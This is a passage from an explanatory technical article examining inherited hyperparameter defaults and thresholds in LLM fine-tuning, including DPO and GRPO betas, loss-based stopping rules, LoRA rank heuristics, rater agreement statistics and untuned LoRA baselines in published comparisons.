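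Learning rates seem to have been an obstacle in DPO's early months. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert recalls that people needed until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. The accompanying textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, singles out "surprisingly low learning rates". The DPO paper's appendix gave a low rate in the same sentence as the beta. Neither the lecture nor the textbook attributes the difficulty to TRL's default, and people may have had other reasons for starting too high, but an inherited default of 0.00005 probably made the problem worse.

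Hugging Face has since changed the learning rate but kept beta at 0.1. In recent documentation, it lists a learning rate of 0.000001 and notes that this differs from the general default. For LoRA it suggests about 0.00001, which agrees with the tenfold difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning that the JD team observed.

EasyDeL, another training library, also sets beta to 0.1 by default, with a learning rate of 0.000001. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* guide recommends starting with a beta of 0.1. In AWS's serverless DPO service, customers choose a few settings and Amazon presets the others "using optimized defaults", a phrase that does not specify which model or data they were optimised for. Customers who want the full list of settings have to use one of two other SageMaker services.

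By 2026, a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001 were so conventional that researchers could use them without a citation. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, call them "standard DPO choices", which is accurate as a description of what people do.

TRL also applies its default beta to losses in which beta means something else. Users can replace DPO's loss with several alternatives that share the beta setting, including identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))². In IPO, beta sets a target for the gap Δ, and the default of 0.1 makes that target 5. When Viano and colleagues ran IPO with the gap adjusted for answer length, they used a beta of 0.8 and a tenth of the standard learning rate to get good results. A developer who switches TRL to IPO and changes nothing else keeps a beta that came from experiments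 with a different loss.

### What a search found

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant of DPO and tuned ordinary DPO carefully to compare the two fairly. They trained two sizes of model, each in a base version and an "instruct" version that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. For each model, they fixed the learning rate and tried seven betas: 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They then tried four more learning rates with each of the two best betas. These values performed best for ordinary DPO:

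| Model | Best β | Best learning rate, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights, base | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights, instruct | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, base | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, instruct | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The default beta was among the candidates but was never the best. The best values were between 2 and 20 times smaller. The best learning rates were all within a factor of two of the one in the 2023 appendix. TRL adopted the appendix's beta but for a while left out its learning rate, which has held up better.

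Luck is an unlikely explanation. If all seven betas worked equally well and the best one in each search were random, the probability that all four would fall below 0.1 is (3/7)⁴, or about 3%. This figure is only a rough guide because the four searches drew on the same collection of prompts and so weren't fully independent. For the two base models, the best beta was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller one might have done better.

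The table is limited evidence against 0.1. It lists the winning betas without the scores of the others, so a reader can't tell whether the default scored half a point lower or ten. The study evaluated its models on two benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two answers. A small beta lets the model move further toward the kind of answer GPT-4 Turbo picks, but it may also let the model lose more of its earlier abilities, which these benchmarks do not measure.

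The best beta also changed with the reference model. Pan and colleagues' method uses a reference model that has already gone through preference training, and its best betas were between 0.05 and 0.2. The default of 0.1 would have been a good guess for this method but a poor one for ordinary DPO, so comparing two methods at "standard" settings can mislead.

Model size may also matter. Viano and colleagues used the standard beta for most methods on models with seven or eight billion weights. For models with 1.7 billion weights or fewer, they retuned the competing methods because they had seen that the best settings could be very different at that scale.

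### GRPO's beta goes to zero

Beta has changed more in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with a beta of 0.04. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page for TRL 0.14.0 lists the same value as the default. By version 0.22.1 the default was 0, which removes the KL penalty.

For each token, the penalty is β(x − log x − 1), where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. The answer's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Together, the advantage and the penalty give a push of A − β(1 − x) on the token's log-probability.

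If the token has become more likely, x is between 0 and 1, and the pull back toward the reference model is always less than beta. With a beta of 0.04, the pull is less than 4% of the push from an answer one standard deviation above average. If the token has become ten times less likely, x is 10 and the pull is 36% of that push. The penalty also acts on every token of every answer, whereas the advantages within a group add up to zero. A small beta can therefore matter over a long run even though its effect in a single step is small.

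Hugging Face explains the change, but it doesn't explain DPO's 0.1. The documentation for version 0.22.1 cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero* as one of several studies showing that GRPO does not need the penalty. It adds that leaving the penalty out has become common practice, and gives *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *DAPO* as examples. Setting beta to zero also makes training faster and reduces memory use, because the software doesn't load the reference model.

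The three studies support a narrower claim than the default implies. All of them trained models to reason on problems, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead of GRPO. PPO is an older method that trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. The result makes it plausible, but does not show, that GRPO can also do without the penalty.

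The type of reward is the condition most likely to matter. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and a model trained without a penalty may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. The first reason mostly doesn't apply when a program checks whether an equation's solution is right, because the check works equally well on unusual answers. It still applies when another language model judges answers for politeness or safety. TRL accepts both kinds of reward and sets the penalty to zero by default for both.

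In version 0.22.1, TRL records the KL divergence only if beta is above zero. A developer who keeps the new default therefore loses both the penalty and the measurement of how far the model has drifted.

verl, another open-source library for reinforcement learning, went a different way. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, last updated in May 2025, lists the penalty as off by default but tells users to switch it on for GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.001. For Dr. GRPO, the variant proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, it tells them to leave it off.

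| Software and version | KL penalty for GRPO |
|---|---|
| TRL 0.14.0 | on, β = 0.04 |
| TRL 0.22.1 | off, β = 0 |
| verl, May 2025 | off by default; users told to switch it on, with β = 0.001 |

TRL's maintainers set the default penalty to zero specifically for GRPO, whereas verl's defaults serve several algorithms, and many of them suit PPO. For instance, verl generates one answer per prompt by default, which leaves GRPO with no group to compare an answer with, so users are instructed to raise the number. Someone who compared only the default values would conclude that the two libraries agree about the penalty, but verl's instructions for GRPO are to use it. Even Hugging Face sets it to 0.001 in one GRPO example, in an index of papers that TRL supports.

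Appeals to common practice now deserve some caution. Before TRL made zero the default beta for GRPO, projects that left out the KL penalty had chosen to do so, but many now leave it out because TRL does. If a survey next year finds that nearly all GRPO projects use a beta of zero, the result will partly reflect TRL's default.

### Seed 3407

Some of the numbers people copy, such as random seeds, have no effect that anyone could tune. The sample script in Hugging Face's documentation that combines DPO with LoRA uses Unsloth's software and sets `random_state = 3407`. The same number appears throughout Unsloth's notebooks and has spread from there into many private scripts.

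A random seed is the starting point for a pseudo-random number generator. In fine-tuning, these numbers determine the initial values of LoRA's matrix A, the order of the examples and which values dropout sets to zero. Running the same code with the same seed on the same machine should give the same or nearly the same result.

The number almost certainly comes from the title of a 2021 paper by David Picard, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, although the sample script doesn't mention it. Picard trained image classifiers with up to 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and with fewer seeds on the much larger ImageNet. Most seeds gave similar accuracy, but with so many attempts it was easy to find one that did much better or worse than average.

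The title jokingly recommends what the paper warns against. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 seeds will land nearly four standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. A researcher who reports only that run will seem to have found a better method.

Any advantage the random seed 3407 may have had in image models cannot carry over to a language model. The seed determines a stream of random numbers, which the software assigns to the weights in an order that depends on the model's shape and the code. The same stream gives a different network an unrelated starting point, so for a LoRA run, 3407 is as good a seed as 1 or 2.

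The seed 3407 is no better or worse than any other, so copying it does no harm. A fixed seed lets a developer repeat a run and look for the cause of a failure. In the sample script, 3407 alone doesn't fully make this possible, because it applies only to the LoRA matrices. The trainer has its own seed, which the script leaves at the default of 42 (a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*). If a developer changed 3407 to see how much luck mattered, the order of the examples would still depend on the trainer's default seed.

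The main risk is running only one seed. If scores differ by half a point between two values of beta and by a full point between two seeds, a single run of each beta is very weak evidence about which is better. When everyone uses the same seed, this problem is easier to overlook because every rerun reproduces the first result.

### An equivalence that the code broke

Software can also make a rule fail in practice when it is correct in theory. Large batches often don't fit into a graphics processor's memory, so developers use gradient accumulation, in which the software works through several small batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. Until late 2024, much of the most widely used training code gave a different update for four batches of 8 examples than for one batch of 32, although tutorials taught that the updates were the same and accumulation was only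 slower.

In ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the loss for a batch is the average over all its tokens. The code mistakenly averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results, as if every small batch had the same number of tokens.

Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. Averaging the two means gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5. The correct average over all 100 tokens is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0)/100 = 1.1.

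The gradient has the same error as the reported loss. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the wrong average gives each token in the short batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long batch a weight of 1/180. A token in the short batch therefore counts nine times as much as one in the long batch. A model trained this way learns too much from short answers and too little from long ones.

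In October 2024 the writer Benjamin Marie reported that runs with and without gradient accumulation gave different losses when they should have matched. Unsloth traced the difference to how the loss was averaged and published a correction, and Hugging Face fixed its training code soon afterwards. Few people check a statement that looks like arithmetic, but anyone could have found the problem by training on the same data with one batch of 32 and with four accumulated batches of 8, then comparing the loss curves.

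The error's effect depended on the data. The two averages agree if all the small batches contain about the same number of tokens, as they do when a developer packs examples together to a fixed length. The error didn't affect ordinary DPO either, since its loss is an average over pairs and small batches usually contain equal numbers of pairs. The error was largest when a dataset mixed one-line answers with long ones and each small batch held only one or two examples.

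The same mistake can occur when several processors share a batch, because each computes its own average. TRL inherits an option to count the tokens across all processors first. Hugging Face's documentation lists this option as off by default in version 0.14.0 and on by default in version 0.22.1.

Whether 1.5 is an error depends on what the developer intends. The original GRPO loss deliberately averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so that a short answer counts as much as a long one. *DAPO* proposed averaging over all tokens instead, because the original formula penalises long, poor answers too lightly. Hugging Face had made the token average the default by version 0.22.1, and verl also uses it by default. With the numbers above, the original formula gives 1.5 and the newer one gives 1.1, and both are legitimate. The error in gradient accumulation was that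 the code switched from one to the other whenever a developer ran short of memory. verl's documentation rightly states that the size of the small batches should not affect how training behaves, and a developer can check this in an afternoon.

### What defaults are good for

Libraries still have good reason to include defaults. Pan and colleagues' search took up to 15 runs of ordinary DPO for each model. If each run took a day, at Diehl's price of about $43 a day, 15 runs would cost roughly $645 for the search alone. A hobbyist, or a company that wants a slightly more polite chatbot, is better off with a default beta of 0.1 that works tolerably.

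Defaults also spread corrections. When Hugging Face lowered TRL's learning rate for DPO, even users who had never heard of the problem got the better value the next time they installed the library. The fix to gradient accumulation reached users the same way. Old blog posts don't update automatically, so people who follow a tutorial that specifies a learning rate of 0.00005 will still get that value.

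Shared values also make results easier to compare. If two groups train on different preference data and both leave beta at 0.1, a reader can attribute the difference between their models to the data with more confidence than if each group had chosen its own beta. But two groups that both report "default settings" may not have used the same values, because defaults change between software versions. Between TRL 0.14.0 and 0.22.1, GRPO's default beta went from 0.04 to 0, the loss went from being averaged over answers to being averaged over tokens, and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, rose from 0.9 to 1.0. A script that set none of these would have run under both versions but trained the model differently.

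Developers can avoid most of this by saving the library version and every setting with each run, including the settings they left at their defaults. They can also test a few alternatives to the defaults that have the strongest evidence against them. For DPO on a model like those that Pan and colleagues trained, they could keep TRL's current learning rate and try betas of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005. These values include the default beta, as well as the best beta for three of the four models.

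## Thresholds: when a number is used to decide that something is wrong or enough

A bad threshold is harder to catch than a bad default, which a developer can often discover by trying another value. Someone who stops training when the loss reaches a certain number, or stops collecting data at a thousand examples, never sees the model they would have gotten by continuing, so they have nothing to compare theirs with.

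### A training loss below 0.2

Unsloth warns in its hyperparameter guide that if the training loss drops below 0.2, "your model is likely overfitting". The company gives no source or experiment for the number.

Other guides set different thresholds. *Training Your Own LoRAs*, a guide to a program called text-generation-webui, advises stopping once the loss goes below 1.0, because the model will start to forget what it knew. It allows 0.5 for developers who want very predictable output. In June 2023 the program gained a setting to stop automatically at a chosen loss, with a hint beside it that 1.5 to 1.8 was reasonable. Unsloth's *Tutorial* for Llama 3 describes 0.5 to 1.0 as a good sign in many cases. Datature, whose software trains models on images and text, rates a final loss below 0.5 as excellent for high-quality datasets. A loss of 0.4 is therefore excellent by Datature's scale, acceptable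 by Unsloth's warning, and well below the level at which *Training Your Own LoRAs* advises stopping.

Because the loss is an average of negative logarithms, e^(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. This mean is 0.82 at a loss of 0.2, 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.37 at 1.0. How high the mean should be depends on how predictable the text is.

Suppose a developer trains a model to label messages as safe or unsafe, and every answer is a fixed template of 39 tokens plus one token for the verdict. A model that has learned the template perfectly but gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693/40, or about 0.017 per token. This is less than a tenth of Unsloth's threshold for overfitting, but the model hasn't overfitted. It has learned the template, which new answers will also contain, but it can't tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

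Something like this may have happened to a Hugging Face forum user who was fine-tuning Google's Gemma 4. The training loss was near zero, but the model did poorly even on its own training examples. The first possible cause listed in a reply in the thread, *VLM Fine tuning*, was that the software was computing the loss over the whole conversation. The loss would then mostly reflect the long prompt and template, so it could be low even if the model had barely learned the few "safe" and "unsafe" tokens.

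With free prose, the threshold can instead miss memorisation. There are usually several good next words, so even a predictor that gave each word exactly the probability that a company's writers would choose it would have a substantial loss on their answers, say 1.8. Its loss on a large training set of those answers would be about the same. If a model's training loss falls to 1.0 on that set, the model must have memorised parts of the answers, even though 1.0 is five times the threshold.

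The meaning of a low training loss also depends on the epoch. Training software measures the loss on a batch before it updates the weights on that batch, so during the first epoch the training loss comes from examples the model hasn't trained on yet. Unless the dataset contains duplicates, a loss of 0.15 in the first epoch means the answers are easy to predict. The same loss in the third epoch could come from memorising.

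The direct test for overfitting is whether held-out loss rises while training loss keeps falling. This test needs no universal threshold because it compares a run with its own earlier results. Further down the same guide, Unsloth also recommends this test, advising readers to stop training when the evaluation loss increases for a few steps.

The advice on what to change when a run crosses the 0.2 threshold has reversed. An older copy of Unsloth's *LoRA Hyperparameters Guide* listed "Increase learning rate" first among its remedies for overfitting. The current version warns that a high learning rate often causes overfitting, especially in short runs.

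### Better answers from overfitted models

Held-out loss can also mislead, because it depends on one particular wording of each answer. Two groups of researchers have found that a model's answers can improve while its held-out loss gets worse.

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, deliberately overfitted several language models by training each one for 20 epochs on the same 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. Then they had the models continue texts from Wikipedia, the BBC and a fiction collection, always choosing the most probable next token, and paid people to compare these continuations with the human originals.

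Raters judged 25.6% of the longer continuations from the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to be at least as good as the original before this training and 42.9% after it, even though the loss on the held-out openings rose from about 3.6 to 6.0. The overfitted model put nearly all its probability on a single token, so its loss was very large wherever the human writer had chosen a different word, even if the model's choice was also good. Fewer than 2% of the overfitted models' texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training set, so the models were not just copying it.

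The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of overfitting, because models that always choose the most probable token tend to repeat themselves. With ordinary random sampling, the original model scored 38.5%, which leaves a gain of about four points. Lowering the sampling temperature also concentrates probability on fewer tokens, but Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Temperature* that it did not reproduce the gain in variety. The raters in the 2024 study chose the continuation they preferred, and their preferences are a poor guide to whether an overfitted model would still give correct facts or refuse a dangerous request.

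The second result comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition maths and graduate-level science. Every run in this table had 51,200 updates with one example each, so runs with fewer distinct examples repeated each one more often. "Tokens matched" is the share of training tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

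| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B tokens matched | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Olmo's accuracy more than doubled as it memorised its training set, even though its validation loss kept rising. A developer who followed the 0.2 rule, or who stopped when the validation loss rose, would probably have ended these runs too early. The usual advice on epochs would have had the same effect. Unsloth recommends one to three epochs, but Kopiczko and colleagues got their best results with eight or more.

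One proposed new stopping rule is to add epochs until the model matches nearly all its training tokens. Qwen3-4B did best at a 96% match and then lost more than half its accuracy with further training, so the rule may not be universal. Much of the gain from extra epochs may also be specific to long solutions. Olmo finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished answers count as wrong.

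Developers can avoid choosing between these rules by saving a copy of the model after each epoch and grading each copy's answers to held-out questions. Held-out loss takes little compute to measure and is still useful as a warning, especially when the exact wording matters.

### A thousand good examples

The claim that a thousand good examples are enough goes back to *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023) by Zhou and colleagues, which Diehl's tutorial mentions. Its model was the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA, with 65 billion weights. Most of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote others themselves, aiming for varied questions and a consistent style of answer.

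On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If they are right, a thousand examples can be enough for a large model that already knows the material, but there is no reason to expect the same of a small model or an unfamiliar subject.

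The researchers also trained seven-billion-parameter models on 2,000 to 32,000 examples from Stack Exchange, and training on the larger sets did not improve the answers. This supports the broader point that more of the same data may not help. But the comparison started at 2,000 examples, so it does not show that anything changes at 1,000.

The short version of LIMA's claim also leaves out the training procedure. LIMA trained for 15 epochs, found that held-out perplexity did not track answer quality, and chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand. A developer who combines LIMA's thousand examples with Unsloth's one to three epochs is following two pieces of advice that nobody tested together.

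A reader of one of Raschka's articles was fine-tuning a model to summarise medical findings and found that five epochs on 1,000 examples worked much better than one epoch on 5,000. The reader asked whether training for many epochs on a small dataset was bad practice. Raschka replied that how many epochs to use was still an open problem, that many epochs on a small dataset raise the risk of overfitting, and that the way to find out was to test a checkpoint after each epoch.

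Two years later, Kopiczko and colleagues' results agreed with the reader's. With the number of updates held fixed, training on 400 examples worked better than training on 51,200, so repetition was a better use of the same computing time than new examples were. This may seem to go further than LIMA, but it doesn't show that new examples are useless.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that question. They trained Olmo for 16 epochs on maths solutions written by one of two other models. With solutions from the stronger model, which had eight billion weights, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. The same increase raised it only from 20.6% to 20.8% when the solutions came from the weaker model, which had 0.6 billion weights, so whether 400 examples were enough depended on which model had written them.

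It can be hard to tell which training examples are good. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo only on solutions with a wrong final answer, it did about as well as when they trained it only on correct ones. On the science questions, it scored 29.3% after training on the wrong solutions and 23.4% after training on the correct ones. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. Filtering for correct answers would have removed useful examples, at least for this kind of training.

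For some tasks, a thousand examples are too few. Baseten, which hosts AI models for other businesses, trained a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model to write clinical notes (*Practical LoRA Research*, 2025). Another model graded each note on five pass-or-fail criteria. With 1,000 training examples, the notes averaged about 1.7 or 1.8 out of 5, and scores kept rising up to 30,000 examples, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size.

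A curve like that has no point at which the data becomes enough. Each doubling adds about the same improvement, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples helps about as much as going from 15,000 to 30,000 and takes a fifteenth as many new examples. A developer with 1,000 examples can train on 250, 500 and all 1,000, then use the scores to decide whether another thousand is worth paying for.

### Matching the LoRA rank to the dataset

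Another kind of threshold sets how large the rank must be for a dataset of a given size. In a comment on Raschka's article, a reader described one version found in an Unsloth notebook, which was to choose the rank so that the number of trainable parameters roughly equals the number of tokens in the dataset. The notebook's justification was "the idea of scaling laws", with no particular law or experiment cited.

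The number of trainable parameters is easy to compute. A weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs gets r(d_in + d_out) of them at rank r. In a common seven-billion-weight design, each of the 32 layers has four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three that connect 4,096 values with 11,008. If a developer puts LoRA on all of them, each unit of rank adds

32 × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) ≈ 2.5 million parameters.

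A dataset of 1,000 answers with 200 tokens each has 200,000 tokens, so the notebook's rule gives a rank of 0.08, which is impossible. Under the same rule, a rank of 16 would require 40 million tokens, or 200,000 such answers. Unsloth's own guide recommends a rank of 16 or 32 without reference to dataset size.

Baseten gives a more careful argument for rules of this kind. If a model can store about 2 bits of information per parameter and each training token carries about 1 bit, LoRA's matrices would be full when the number of training tokens reached twice the number of trainable parameters. The 2-bit figure matches what Allen-Zhu and Li measured in 2024, but they trained whole models from scratch on made-up facts. LoRA's small matrices, added to a pretrained model, may behave differently.

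Baseten tested ranks from 1 to 64 on the clinical notes. With 1,000 examples, every rank scored about the same. With 30,000, only ranks 1 and 4 scored below full fine-tuning. So a rank can be too low for a dataset, and on this task 8 was high enough for 30,000 examples.

The formula itself did less well. The loss began to level off at about 5,000 examples for rank 1 and about 10,000 for rank 4. If capacity grows in proportion to rank, the loss for rank 4 should have begun to level off at about 20,000, the figure Baseten projects. These readings are rough because they come from only four dataset sizes.

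The predicted number of examples a LoRA adapter can hold depends on which tokens Baseten counts. LoRA adds about 2.1 million parameters per unit of rank to this model, enough to store 4.1 million bits. Baseten describes the notes as about 1,000 tokens long. At that length, about 4,100 examples would fill a rank-1 adapter, which is close to what Baseten observed. But its capacity calculation counts only about 200 tokens per example, which would put the limit near 21,000 examples.

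Baseten also kept alpha at 32 for every rank, so the multiplier on LoRA's correction was 32 at rank 1 and 0.5 at rank 64. Under Adam, this 64-fold difference is like training rank 1 with a learning rate and an initial A eight times as large. The difference in effective learning rate might explain why the lower ranks had lower loss after 5,000 examples, which a shortage of capacity can't explain.

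After 25,000 examples the order had reversed, and each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss by about 0.009, a gradual improvement with no obvious cutoff. Baseten adds that ranks of 16 to 64 are enough for customers with 100,000 to more than a million examples, though it can't publish those results for privacy reasons. If the required rank grew in proportion to the number of examples, starting from rank 1 at 5,000 examples, a million examples would need a rank of 200.

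The formula overestimates the capacity needed, most likely because it gives LoRA room to store the whole dataset, which the 0.2 loss rule is supposed to prevent. Learning to write clinical notes takes much less room than memorizing 30,000 of them. Raschka made a similar guess in reply to the reader, that fine-tuning often steers a model's behavior more than it adds knowledge. Baseten itself calls the bits-per-token framing misleading, because a repetitive business task might need only rank 4 to 8 however many examples there are, while varied mathematical proofs might need 64 or more.

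Its advice is to start with a rank of 8 to 16. A developer can check whether that is enough by training again at double the rank with a retuned learning rate, and keep the lower rank if the scores don't improve.

### Agreement between human raters

People also apply thresholds to the data itself. When two raters label the same answers, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

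κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers the raters agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Many papers then translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had classified patients for multiple sclerosis. People who copy the scale tend to leave out this caveat, as happened with Boehm's footnote to the cone of uncertainty.

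The same raters can fall into different bands depending on what they rate. In this invented example, two people each label 100 model answers as safe or unsafe, first from a set that is half unsafe and then from one that is mostly safe.

| | Half unsafe | Mostly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "safe" | 40 | 75 |
| Both choose "unsafe" | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first chooses "unsafe" | 10 | 10 |
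| Only the second chooses "unsafe" | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The raters agree on 80 answers in each set, but their kappa is labeled "moderate" in the first and barely "fair" in the second. The lower kappa reflects how rarely they agree on unsafe answers in the second set, which is mostly safe. When one rater marks an answer there unsafe, the other agrees only a third of the time. But the difference between the two labels doesn't show that the raters had become less careful.

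With 100 answers, the confidence intervals are also wider than the bands. The approximate 95% interval for the first kappa is 0.44 to 0.76, which covers most of "moderate" and most of "substantial". For the second, it is from just below zero to 0.52.

Whether a given kappa is good enough depends on how the developer will use the labels. Suppose every answer in the balanced set has a correct label and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Kappa is then (1 − 2e)², so a kappa of 0.60 means each rater is wrong about 11% of the time. If three such raters vote, the majority is wrong only about 3.5% of the time, so the combined labels can be quite accurate even when agreement between raters is only "moderate".

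The calculation doesn't work when there is no correct label, as with many judgments of tone or politeness. Two raters may disagree because they want different things from a model, and a majority vote would hide that. A developer who runs DPO on the majority's choices can't recover the disagreement unless someone has kept the individual ratings.

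## Claimed gains and the baselines behind them

When researchers report that their method beats LoRA by five points, the gain may come from a badly trained LoRA baseline, which readers tend to notice less than the new method. LoRA can easily train badly when researchers give it a learning rate that suits another method.

### Two curves over the learning rate

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on maths problems at twelve learning rates. They used ordinary LoRA and several variants, including PiSSA, which builds its two small matrices from the largest components of the original weights. This table gives the average accuracy over three runs at seven of those rates, with rank 128 and batches of 64.

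| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 |
| 0.000063 | 13.23% | 18.11% | +4.88 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | +3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73% | 20.59% | +0.86 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |
| 0.002 | 13.33% | 9.57% | −3.76 |

Someone who trained both methods at a learning rate of 0.00002 could truthfully report that PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.55 points, or by 50% in relative terms. At 0.0011, LoRA is ahead by 4.30 points. With each method at its own best rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, well within the variation between LoRA's three runs (a standard deviation of 0.79).

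A simple model shows how a shared learning rate can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose methods A and B have accuracy curves of the same height and shape, and each loses c·d² points when the learning rate is d powers of ten away from its best value. B's best rate is ten times lower than A's. If both are trained at a rate d powers of ten below A's best, A loses c·d² and B loses c(d − 1)², so B leads by c(2d − 1). With c = 5, B leads by 5 points at its own best rate and by 15 points at a rate ten times lower still. For a given c, the lead depends only on how far the shared rate is from the midpoint between the two best rates on a log scale. Using the same rate for both methods therefore favours the one whose best rate is closer to it.

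Lee and colleagues attribute the different peaks to curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends around the starting point. For a loss of ½λθ², a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so training diverges once η exceeds 2/λ. Higher curvature therefore calls for a smaller learning rate. On a small Qwen3 model, PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's curvature, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. Two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, started with up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower, so curvature predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

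### What 64 papers had tuned

Lee and colleagues checked how often researchers tuned the baseline in 64 papers that proposed variants of LoRA and compared them with the original. Of these papers, 54 had appeared at major conferences or in journals, six were well-cited preprints, and four were recent preprints.

Lee and colleagues count 46 of the 64 papers as using a fixed learning rate. Some of these tried more than one rate, because a setting counted as tuned only if the paper tried at least three values for the LoRA baseline. The LoRA-GA paper, which tried two learning rates, therefore counts as untuned, as does any paper that tuned only its new method. Only one paper, on a method called FourierFT, varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. Many of the papers that met the standard for tuning reported only the best score, so a reader cannot tell whether the search found each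 method's best performance.

An untuned baseline's learning rate may be close to its best one, so the audit alone doesn't show that any claimed gain was false. Lee and colleagues therefore ran LoRA and nine variants themselves, trying up to 16 learning rates for each. They also varied the batch size and the rank for some models, and kept alpha equal to the rank throughout.

| Model and task | Methods | Gap between highest and lowest peak |
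|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights, maths | 10 | 0.84 points |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, maths | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, maths | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, maths | 5 | 1.81 |

The researchers summarise this as similar peak performance, "within 1–2%". However, they compared all ten methods only on the two smallest models, and the comparison on Gemma is weak evidence. All ten methods brought Gemma to about 37% on eight sets of commonsense questions. Three of the sets offer two answers, one offers three and four mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 35%. The methods could therefore have tied because they all taught the model almost nothing. The maths and code results are more convincing, because scores there rose and fell steeply with the learning rate, yet the methods' best scores were still nearly equal.

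Few papers include such a comparison, partly because it takes so much computing power. Testing five methods on the Gemma maths task at twelve learning rates and three batch sizes, with three runs of each combination, took 540 training runs. A team with less computing power can tune the learning rate and keep the batch size fixed. In Lee and colleagues' tests of PiSSA, tuning the learning rate raised accuracy to about 20.6% at each of the three batch sizes, while tuning the batch size with the learning rate held at 0.00002 gave at most 16.1%.

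### An eleven-point lead that disappears

A separate team, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), had reached much the same conclusion a month earlier in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, after testing 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments. In one experiment, they trained the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 100,000 maths examples at eight learning rates and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

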